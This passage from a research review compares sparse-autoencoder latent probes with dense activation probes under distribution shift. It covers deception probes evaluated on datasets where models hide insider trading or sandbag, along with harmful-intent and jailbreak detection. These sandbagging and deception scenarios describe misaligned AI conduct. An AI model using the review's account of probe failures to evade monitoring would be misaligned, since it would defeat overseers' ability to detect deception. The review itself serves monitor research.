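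To test the probes on shifted data, Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, and separately changed the format between single messages and longer conversations. They tested both shifts on two categories, harassment and violence, for a total of four cases. The latent probes transferred worse than last-token dense probes in the two cases where the language changed, while the change of format affected all the methods more equally. The dense probe with the added question transferred at least as well as the plain dense probe in all four cases.

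This comparison measures which probe does better on the shifted data when both score the same on familiar data. A latent probe that scores higher on familiar data could still only match the other probe on the shifted data. The test sets are also small, with 522 passages per category before any split by language or format, so modest differences may be due to chance.

### Questions that have no answer

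In the studies so far, the test data differed from the training data in language, wording or disguise. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) changed what the property looks like. They trained probes to detect whether a question is answerable from the text before it, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They then tested the probes on four other datasets. One has similar questions about short passages, and another, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions. In the third, the model must complete an equation that may contain an unknown variable. In the fourth, it must say whether it knows the age of a person, who is either a famous actor or has an invented name.

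The researchers looked for single latents that classified the SQuAD examples well at the last token. The best reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a dense probe. At the later of the two layers they examined, transfer went in every direction:

| Test set | Best-matching latents | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | A few matched the dense probe | Moderately good |
| Equations | Several did well | Did well |
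| Famous people | A few did fairly well | Did badly |
| BoolQ | Did badly | Varied with the training sample |

On the famous people data, some latents succeeded where a dense probe failed, as supporters of sparse probes would hope. But only a few of the leading latents did well, and their SQuAD scores would not reliably have identified them. Someone would need labelled examples about famous people to choose a latent, and could use the same examples to train a better dense probe.

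Allowing up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not outperform the best single latent on the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with more than 80% accuracy on that dataset, though often not one they would have chosen using SQuAD. Ten dense probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD also had very different scores on the other datasets. Training on BoolQ instead mostly made both kinds of probe worse.

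Accounts of the early Anthropic result from Bricken and colleagues also differ. Heindrich and colleagues write that the latents could transfer well to other languages in some settings but were brittle. Tillman and Mossing list the same work among those in which latents transferred worse. The two descriptions are compatible if transfer depended on the setting, as it did with answerability.

### Results in favour of latents

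Gallifant and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), reported that latent probes beat dense ones on several safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over tokens, converted each to a yes-or-no value using a threshold, and gave the classifier all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the dense baselines used only one token. They also applied the same threshold to their own pooled latents and got worse results.

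Gallifant and colleagues used the whole dictionary, so their result is also weak evidence for restricting a probe. It suggests that latents can be good inputs for a classifier, but not that a classifier does better with only a few of them.

The strongest favourable result under a real change of distribution comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), in which the interpretability company Goodfire reports on its own system, built for the Japanese internet company Rakuten. The system marks names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the probes only on invented messages, but the probes had to work on real ones.

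Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and classified every token. The latent probe was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on the 32,768 latents of an SAE. The main dense baseline used boosted decision trees. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, and chose the best type of classifier for each kind of input. It trained attention probes too, and tuned them extensively.

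On real messages, the latent probe caught a larger share of the personal details than any other probe. The plain dense probe's performance dropped much more than the latent probe's between synthetic and real data, and the attention probes' drop was between the two. A small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the latent probe when a detail had to be marked exactly, and beat it when marking half of the detail was enough. Rakuten deployed the latent probe.

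This deserves more weight than most company announcements because Goodfire reports strong baselines, including one that beat its own method on one measure. Caution is still needed because a decision tree uses only one input at each step. That suits latents much better than raw entries, for the same reason that taking a maximum does. The attention probes avoid this problem but differ from the latent probe in other ways, such as how heavily training weighted rare classes. Goodfire also describes no limit on how many latents the forest could use, so this too tests latents as inputs more than it tests sparsity.

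Goodfire's latent probes also coped better with wrong training labels, even on English data, where they otherwise had no advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit, but they tested a different kind of error. Goodfire relabelled one type of personal detail as another, for example a name as an address, so the labels still separated personal details from ordinary text. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped yes to no, which corrupts the distinction the probe has to learn.

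With the early result withdrawn, little evidence remains about very small samples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* includes latent probes in tests with one to ten examples of spam, but gives them 1,024 latents, so they were barely sparse. Its main finding, which concerns probes of all kinds, is that adding many negative examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on email spam, but by only 0.012 on text-message spam, which they had not trained on.

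### Comparisons from 2026

Newer SAEs have narrowed the gap on some benchmarks. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) apply a learned linear transformation to the activations before looking for sparse features, and use the same directions to detect a feature and to rebuild the activations from it. Probes on these features beat both older SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, when the number of features was small, but the gains were marginal on the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that better SAEs have resolved the earlier objections, including those about distribution shift, but marginal gains on the datasets that prompted those objections are weak evidence for that claim.

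A good score on such benchmarks may also be weak evidence that a dictionary has found real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* set parts of an SAE to random values and kept them fixed while the rest trained. For two SAE designs treated this way, probes using one latent were about as accurate as those on fully trained SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared a trained SAE on Gemma 3 4B with features taken from the model's raw dimensions, which need no training. On classifying biographies by occupation, the two were practically equal at every number of features. On identifying languages, the SAE was clearly ahead only with one or two features.

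In other comparisons, whether latents or raw activations work better depends on the model and the property being probed. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on two Gemma 2 models. The latent probe was less accurate than the dense one, though a few large weights made it easier to interpret. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) probed for properties of languages. In Llama 3.2 1B, latents were more informative in early layers and raw activations in later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, raw activations were better for language family and syntax, while latents were better for phonology (sound patterns).

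Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a shift that neither kind of probe handles well. In their synthetic data, the first concept appears with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third appear together only in the test data. When there were more concepts than dimensions, linear probes failed on this new combination. SAEs also failed to recover the concepts in it, even when they were trained with the true values. Solving for the concept strengths separately for each input recovered them.

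The most encouraging result for latents under a shift comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected latents using jailbreaks that wrap a request in other text, then used them to block types of attack not used in the selection, including ones that rewrite the request. On every model tested, this balanced safety and usefulness better than the strongest method that steers along dense directions, which made Llama 3.1 8B far less useful. But steering has to avoid side effects on everything else the model does, while a probe only has to rank inputs correctly, so latents that work well for steering won't necessarily make a better monitor.

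### Why the results disagree

The main comparisons under a shift differ in several respects at once:

| Comparison | Latents per probe | Tokens the probes read | Result on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 in the main tests | Last token for both | Dense better overall |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Same options for both | Dense better |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000 | All for latents, last for dense | Latents worse in two of four cases |
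| Heindrich and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Last token for both | Mixed |
| Goodfire | No stated limit | Each token separately for both | Latents better |

Pooling and weak baselines explain much of the disagreement about familiar data, but not all of it. Bricken, Gallifant, and Tillman and Mossing all compared pooled latents with dense probes that read one token or pooled badly, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that much of an advantage can vanish when the dense probe pools well. However, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that Gallifant and Kantamneni both examined pooling and still disagreed. Finding out why would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

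Pooling explains much less of the results on shifted data. In four of the five comparisons, both kinds of probe had access to the same tokens, yet the results range from dense probes doing clearly better to latents doing clearly better. Tillman and Mossing gave latents the advantage in pooling, but latents still transferred worse in half the cases.

Goodfire suggests that its result may differ because its shift was larger, its data included Japanese, it classified single tokens, or its dictionary was small, with 8 latents per entry of the activations compared with 32 in most earlier work. The main tests by Kantamneni and colleagues give some evidence against the last explanation, because one of their SAEs had fewer than 5 latents per entry (about 16,000 for 3,584 entries) and its latents gave no advantage. But they ran their shifted tests with a dictionary about eight times as large, so a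 small dictionary might still help under a shift.

Whether latents help may depend on how badly the dense probe fails. Latents did best on Rakuten's real messages and on the questions about famous people, where the performance of dense probes fell sharply. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the dense probe was almost perfect, which left almost no room for improvement. These results fit the idea that restricting a probe helps only when the unrestricted probe has learned something wrong. Two cases are too few to establish this, and neither study showed that a shortcut caused the dense probe's failure.

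Dataset cleaning mainly affects the result of Smith and colleagues, who used latents to find formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts and removed these differences before training any probe. They acknowledge that this probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the differences. It may have helped the sparse probes just as much. Before the cleaning, a latent that responds to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets, so a probe that chose latents by their fit to the labels would probably have selected it.

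## How the dictionary itself fails on new data

A sparse probe can fail on new data even if its latents track the core feature in its training data. An SAE learns its latents from a sample of text, and a latent may stop responding to the same concept when the text looks different. A dense probe reads the activations directly, so it avoids this extra source of error.

### Latents narrower than their descriptions

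Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether their latent probes did poorly on shifted data because they relied on shortcuts or because they relied on sensible latents that stopped working. For three tasks with poor transfer, the researchers took the eight latents whose average activations differed most between the classes. One language model described each latent, another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, and the researchers refitted the probes on only the most relevant latents. If shortcuts had been the main problem, dropping the irrelevant latents should have restored most of the lost AUROC.

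Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for spotting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment, much less than it had originally fallen. For the third task, recognising politicians, Kantamneni and colleagues report a rise of 0.077, but they conclude that this task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUROC fell.

The top-ranked latent for "living room" was described as "mentions of living rooms". On its own, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. The latent represents the English phrase, so its description was too broad.

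A latent that stops activating on unfamiliar inputs can look reliable if the new data contain only negative examples, because it raises no false alarms. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes this point about SAE features in general, and adds that features that exclude unfamiliar inputs well can be much worse at detection on familiar ones.

Latents can also miss inputs without any change of language. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the latent. The method doesn't use a written description, so a bad description can't explain a miss. In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded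 to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the missed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that do activate the latent.

About 6% of the clearly interpretable latents were therefore unreliable even on close imitations of their own examples. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues first discarded 79% of the latents they had sampled for being rare or not responding to shortened versions of their own examples. Average reliability also fell as dictionaries got larger, across seven SAE designs.

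Formatting matters too. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant context or formatting to 1,000 prompts. In all 27 SAEs they examined, these additions changed the latents more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. They then trained linear safety probes on the latents of two models, froze the weights, and altered the prompts. For a frozen linear probe, each latent's share of the change is exact:

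change in score = Σ βᵢ (zᵢ after − zᵢ before)

In one model, latents that repeatedly changed in the same direction contributed 11 times as much to the change in the probe's score as latents with similar weights. In the other model, they contributed 17 times as much. Someone who reads only a probe's weights could therefore miss the latents most likely to cause a failure. These results help explain how latent probes fail, but they don't show that latent probes fail more often than dense probes, whose scores can also change with formatting.

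*At the Edge of Understanding* reports that unusual inputs, including jailbreaks and text with small typos, activate more spurious concepts. It treats this as a sign that the language model itself is processing these inputs poorly. The SAE may instead be inaccurately decomposing activations unlike those it was trained on, and counting active latents doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

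### Information missing from the reconstruction

Smith and colleagues trained harmful-intent probes on SAE reconstructions and found that the loss in AUROC was about 27 times as large on shifted prompts as on held-out ones. It was still 16 times as large after they retrained the SAE on chat data. These probes could use every latent, so the missing information must have been in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

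A small loss can become a large one in at least two ways. Other patterns may have made up for the missing information on familiar prompts but stopped predicting the label well after the shift, or the SAE may reconstruct activations less accurately on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also tried training SAEs on chat data from scratch, resetting some latents before retraining, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAE's data. None of these changes made a significant difference compared with ordinary retraining on chat data, so training the SAE on the relevant kind of prompt was not enough to fix the problem.

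The usual measure of SAE quality can hide such gaps. Researchers often report the share of variance that an SAE explains, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a single direction can dominate this number. If the first PC holds a share *q* of the variance, then

unexplained share = q × (unexplained share of the first PC) + (1 − q) × (unexplained share of the rest)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the first principal component holds about 99.9% of the variance. The SAE reconstructed this component almost perfectly, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance despite missing 33% of the variance in the other components. The first component inflates this total much less in Gemma 2 9B, from the model family Smith and colleagues used, where it holds 70% of the variance.

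*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* compares image classification from the original representation with classification from SAE latents. On the Imagenette dataset, a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 on familiar data. The best combinations of latents from two SAE designs reached 0.897 and 0.752. The linear classifier had more supervision, so part of this gap may come from the training method rather than lost information.

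### General latents with gaps

An SAE can keep all the information about a concept and still lack a latent that reliably detects it. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the example of pigs and mammals. An SAE could have one latent for mammals and one for pigs, and a text about pigs would activate both. But SAE training favours solutions with few active latents, and the SAE can save one by building "mammal" into the pig latent's direction:

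| Latent | Responds to | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" | Mammals other than pigs | Mammal |
| "Pig" | Pigs | Mammal + pig |

The reconstruction is the same, but a text about pigs now needs only one latent. This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) produced it in a toy SAE and proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss when concepts are nested in this way. The exceptions can be hard to predict. For example, *SAEBench* describes a latent for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them.

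Absorption does more damage when the absorbed cases become more common in new data. Suppose a latent for weapons doesn't fire on requests about nerve agents because a more specific latent fires instead. If these requests make up 5% of the harmful training prompts, the weapons latent catches the other 95%. If their share rises to 40% after a shift, it catches only 60% of the harmful prompts. Adding the nerve agent latent to the probe would fix this, but a rule that selects latents by the difference between class averages would probably rank it low, because it doesn't fire on 95% of the harmful training prompts.

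A dense probe can avoid this problem because the activations for pigs still contain the "mammal" direction. The reconstruction contains it too, so absorption doesn't explain why Smith and colleagues' probes did worse on reconstructions.

### Merged concepts

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts tends to mix correlated concepts together. In one of their toy examples, an SAE has a single latent to represent two concepts, A and B, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in another 10%.

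A latent that points exactly along A leaves an average squared error of 0.10, all from the missing B. Tilting the latent to include 0.30 units of B for every unit of A lowers the error to about 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent towards the mixture, and in this example a sparsity penalty doesn't change that. If B appears without A in new data, the latent still responds, about 30% as strongly as it does to A. So when B is a shortcut for A, the probe keeps some of the shortcut even if the latent is chosen perfectly.

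To look for merging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a new latent's concept, the old latent's direction should change along the new one's. These changes were much smaller in large dictionaries than in small ones, but they persisted even with 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so changing the dictionary size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

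Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries merge more concepts. Chanin and colleagues suspect that merging is a major reason SAEs do worse than supervised methods, though their experiments don't test this directly.

In *Feature Hedging*, the merging comes from the SAE's limited size. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead varied how often concepts occur together in the SAE's training data. They generated about 383,000 sentences labelled by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and gradually increased the correlation between pairs such as positive sentiment and science. They then measured how closely the best-matching latent followed each concept.

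Most methods, including ordinary supervised probes, got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5, so correlated data isn't a problem only for dictionaries. The supervised probes matched the concepts much better than the SAEs did. The SAE latents mostly responded to one concept each, but each concept was spread over many latents. Sparse probes kept improving noticeably until they had at least ten features, so a probe limited to one or two is at a disadvantage.

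### Why harmful intent was hard for sparse probes

Some of this evidence bears on the four explanations that Smith and colleagues gave for the poor transfer of their sparse probes:

| Explanation | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts | No single latent fitted the training set, and a small gap generally remained with up to 50 latents. A dense probe can add up many weak concepts, so its success is compatible with this. |
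| The SAE learned the right concepts in a muddled form | Retraining on chat data clearly improved single-latent probes. Absorption and merging show how latents become muddled, but the experiment didn't measure either. |
| The SAE is missing some of the relevant directions | Probes on the full reconstruction lost far more AUROC on shifted prompts than on familiar ones. |
| The SAE represents shortcuts as well as it represents the true signal | A question mark latent was among the best before the data were cleaned. The gap remained after cleaning. |

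The evidence for missing directions is the most direct, because the probes on reconstructions had no limit on the number of latents. If those directions are missing, selecting latents better or having a person approve each one cannot restore them. Smith and colleagues also consider a version of the first explanation in which harmful intent is vague and depends on the labellers' values, but note that the dense probe's good transfer would then be surprising.

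### New combinations of concepts

Nobody knows the correct dictionary for a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues created synthetic activations from a known dictionary *D*. Each activation *h* equals *Dz* exactly, where *z* lists the concepts' strengths. They used more concepts than dimensions (superposition), so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles and the concepts interfere. It is still possible to recover them if only a few are active at a time.

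The label is whether the first concept's strength exceeds 0.5. In training, the first concept appears only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the shifted test only with concepts from the second half. Every concept occurs in training, so only the combinations are new.

The earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions also shows how a linear probe can fail on new combinations. Suppose the first direction is now twice as long as the other two, and active strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The training data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third. One linear probe classifies all of these examples correctly. In terms of the strengths, its rule is

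z₁ − z₃/2 > 1/2

The third concept lowers the score because its direction points partly away from the first one's. This causes no errors in training, where the two never appear together. When they do appear together, the probe misses half of the positive examples, and its accuracy falls to 75%. More training data wouldn't help if it contained only the same combinations of concepts.

A nonlinear method can avoid this by solving for the strengths separately for each input:

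minimise ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle, and with one learned by a classical method that alternates between solving for the strengths and adjusting the directions. They compared both with SAEs and with a linear probe on the activations, using the same type of classifier to predict the label in each case.

| Method | Accuracy on new combinations, up to 500 concepts | Result with 10,000 concepts |
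|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | About 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| Classically learned dictionary | 0.92 | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe | 0.83 | Better than the learned dictionary |
| SAE latents | No consistent advantage over the linear probe | No consistent advantage |

The oracle result shows that a good enough dictionary clearly beats a dense probe on this kind of shift, but such a dictionary is hard to learn. With 10,000 concepts, the strengths recovered by the classical method had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones.

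Part of this collapse may come from a lack of data. The comparison used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so a typical concept appeared about 100 times when there were 500 concepts but only five times when there were 10,000. Real SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens. But a lack of data doesn't explain the SAEs' poor results on small problems. With 100 concepts, the classical method recovered the strengths almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. Given up to 100,000 examples, two SAE designs improved only slightly and a third got worse.

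Barin-Pacela and colleagues have changed their conclusion about which part of the SAE is at fault. In the abstract printed in the conference proceedings in August 2026, they attributed the failure to the encoder and wrote that solving for each input separately helped substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the latest version of the paper, they conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, and the later version should take precedence.

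The evidence that the dictionary itself fails comes from keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing only its encoder with the slower method. The correlation with the true strengths stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the classically learned dictionary, because the SAE's directions were wrong. An exception was the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Its dictionary was nearly as good as the classical one with 100 concepts, but not at larger scales.

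The encoder still contributes to the failure. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of λ, replacing the encoder raised the correlation for some designs, in one case from 0.25 to 0.4. In the same setting, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents on inputs with ten active concepts, and only about one of those latents was correct.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on two real language models with eight text classification datasets, but the training and test data came from the same distribution. It is therefore still unknown whether new combinations of concepts cause SAE probes to fail on real models.

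### Attempts to improve dictionaries

An SAE can score better on standard tests without having better latents. The partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also matched fully trained ones on a test of whether changing latents edits one fact without disturbing others. With tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

Some repairs target a specific fault. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the first principal component before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. This reduced the reconstruction error outside that component by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used SAE dictionaries as a starting point for the classical method. With 100 concepts, starting from a TopK dictionary took five rounds of training to match what a random start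 achieved in about 50. With 5,000 or more concepts, it gave no such benefit.

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested a fix directly on shifted data. They suspected that SAEs learn their own shortcuts from words that often occur together. To break up these patterns, they randomly replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations.

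They applied this to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on two small models. With 20 active latents per token, the absorption score (higher means less absorption) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. With 80 active latents, the score on Gemma fell slightly. Heavier masking reduced absorption further on Pythia but worsened reconstruction.

On the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, masking raised the average AUROC of the latent probes by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. The Gemma gain doesn't seem to come from better probing in general, because the score on ordinary probing tests fell from 74.5 to 74.2 at the same setting. Masking may have helped by reducing absorption, but it also exposes the SAE to more varied activations, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Dense probes on the original activations still did better on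 average for both models.

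## Choosing directions by what they mean

In the comparisons so far, the latents available to a sparse probe were selected using the training labels. This method can't distinguish a core feature from a shortcut that predicts the labels equally well. A person or a language model can sometimes tell them apart by examining what each direction responds to. For example, someone building a deception probe has reason to distrust a direction that responds to medical vocabulary, however well it fits the training labels.

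The reader can keep only the directions that look relevant or delete those that look misleading. Keeping a short list harms the probe if the reader overlooks part of the core feature, while deleting leaves in every shortcut the reader misses.

### A judge that picks principal components

Yoo and Skapars used a short list to improve a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B. In their training data, the model plays a role in a simple scenario that gives it a chance to lie. After dropping ambiguous responses, they had 172 deceptive responses and 59 honest ones. They averaged the activations of one middle layer over each response and computed the 100 principal components with the most variance.

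The probe was tested on three other datasets. In the first, a model acting as a stock trader decides whether to admit using insider information. In the second, a model that has hidden its insider trading has to confirm that there was none. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks, which is called sandbagging. The dense role-play probe transferred fairly well only to the second dataset.

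Before trying a judge, Yoo and Skapars checked whether any small set of components would transfer. Their search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights came from the role-play data, and only the choice of components used labels from the new dataset. They scored each selected set on a held-out fifth of the new data. The search selected 15, 8 and 14 components on average. On the insider trading reports and on sandbagging, the probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

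The role-play data were therefore good enough to fit the weights once the right components had been chosen. Choosing components with labels from the new dataset isn't a usable method, because anyone with those labels could train on them directly, but it sets an upper limit for methods that choose components without them.

Most of the components that transferred were not ones the role-play probe relied on. Ten of that probe's 15 most heavily weighted components are among the 12 with the highest variance, compared with only two of the 13 components the search chose for the insider trading reports and only one of those it chose for sandbagging. This fits the bias towards high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues describe.

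Ranking components using labels from the new dataset didn't find the right ones either. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on each new dataset, ranked the components by that probe's weights, and refitted a probe on role-play using only the top components. On sandbagging, the refitted probe did worse than guessing. This may be because a component can separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but with opposite signs, so a weight fitted on role-play pushes scores on the new dataset the wrong way.

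Yoo and Skapars then had GPT-5-mini judge the components without any data from the new datasets. For each component, they showed it the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low scores for surface cues, verbal habits and phrasing specific to the task. No component scored above 6. They ran the judge twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

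| Probe | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components found with the new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The judge's choice closed 78% of the gap between the dense probe and the upper limit on the insider trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. With test sets of this size, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so sampling error can't explain the gain on insider trading, but the gain on sandbagging is less certain. The remaining dataset is uninformative because the dense probe already scored 0.874 there and most methods did about as well.

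The judge's reasons look sensible. It gave a 6 to component 62, which contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and to component 86, which responds to hedging and defensive public-relations wording. It gave a 3 to component 9, which contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status. But the search had chosen component 9 for two of the three datasets, so a direction that looks irrelevant may still help, perhaps by cancelling part of another one. The search selected five components more than once, and three of them scored 6. Since at least 19 of the 100 components reached that score, five components picked at random would include three or more of them at least about 5% of the time.

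Yoo and Skapars found that the judge's set did better on the two difficult datasets than either the 19 components with the most variance or the 81 components the judge did not select. They did not compare it with random sets of 19, which would have been a more informative control. A random set would include only two or three of the first 12 components on average, so it would drop most of what the role-play probe relies on. That might improve transfer without any judgement about meaning. The comparison with the 81 leftover components doesn't rule this out, because they include components 7, 8, 11 and 12, the four with the most weight in the role-play probe. A whitened probe would also be a useful comparison, since whitening removes the advantage of high-variance directions without anyone having to interpret them.

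All the results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars chose the layer because an earlier study had found that probes transferred best there, which would have helped every probe they compared. The descriptions of the selected components summarise a few examples. They don't establish what the model uses the components for, because Yoo and Skapars did not delete the components while the model was running.

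### Inaccurate descriptions

In the pruning tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, choosing latents by their descriptions helped much less. It produced small gains on two tasks and failed on the third.

Their results for the phrase "living room" show how far descriptions can be trusted. The language model that ranked the descriptions, o1, knew how the test data would differ, so it could mark down latents that seemed likely to fail. These are five of the eight latents:

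| Description, shortened | Relevance rank | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Locations within a house | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The ranking correctly put the computing latent near the bottom. That latent had the second-highest AUROC of the eight in English, so a rule based on labels would probably have kept it, but it was useless in French. However, the laboratory latent ranked last and transferred best. The rank correlation between relevance and AUROC in French is only 0.17 across all eight latents, but 0.75 without the laboratory latent. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the laboratory latent's description may be wrong or that the French test set may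 have a flaw of its own.

Other descriptions were wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a judge looking for geography would have discarded it. The latent that separated human from machine writing by responding to full stops had a description about statistics and measurements. A judge would probably have been correct to discard this one too, but would have based the decision on an inaccurate description.

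### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for deleting misleading latents. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

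Most remedies for shortcuts can't work here. Neither the training set nor any held-out data from the same source contains male nurses to give extra weight to. Whitening changes how much each direction's variance matters, but it provides no basis for choosing between perfect predictors.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained SAEs for many points in the network. They then estimated how much each latent *z* contributed to the classifier's success. If *L* is the classifier's loss on a biography, the effect of deleting the latent is

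effect = L(with z set to 0) − L

Measuring this exactly would require running the model again for every latent. They estimated it from gradients:

effect ≈ −z × (average of ∂L/∂z at ten points between 0 and z)

A large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the latent. The researchers examined the remaining 67 latents by looking at the texts that activated each one most and the words that became more or less likely when they deleted it. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession and set them to zero throughout the network. These included latents that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.

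The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal value there is 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe on named concepts only | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
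| 55 latents deleted using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons deleted using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing latents by interpreting them gave the same average accuracy as choosing them with gender labels from the balanced set, and worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher. Marks and colleagues had also planned to do this with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

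Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by another 13 points, even though it used the same lopsided training set, where gender still predicted profession perfectly. The classifier could have undone the benefit by learning to use any traces of gender that the deletion had missed, so the deletion must have removed gender thoroughly enough for profession to become the easier signal to learn.

Marks used this experiment to illustrate his case for deleting known shortcuts by their meaning. In his comments on Smith and colleagues' post, he wrote that the concept bottleneck was the only other approach he knew of that works without labels separating the shortcut from the intended signal. He was unsure whether interpretability helps to discover such shortcuts. As a harder case, he described a model that outputs what a person believes is correct instead of what the model itself represents as true. Another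 commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could collect better data instead.

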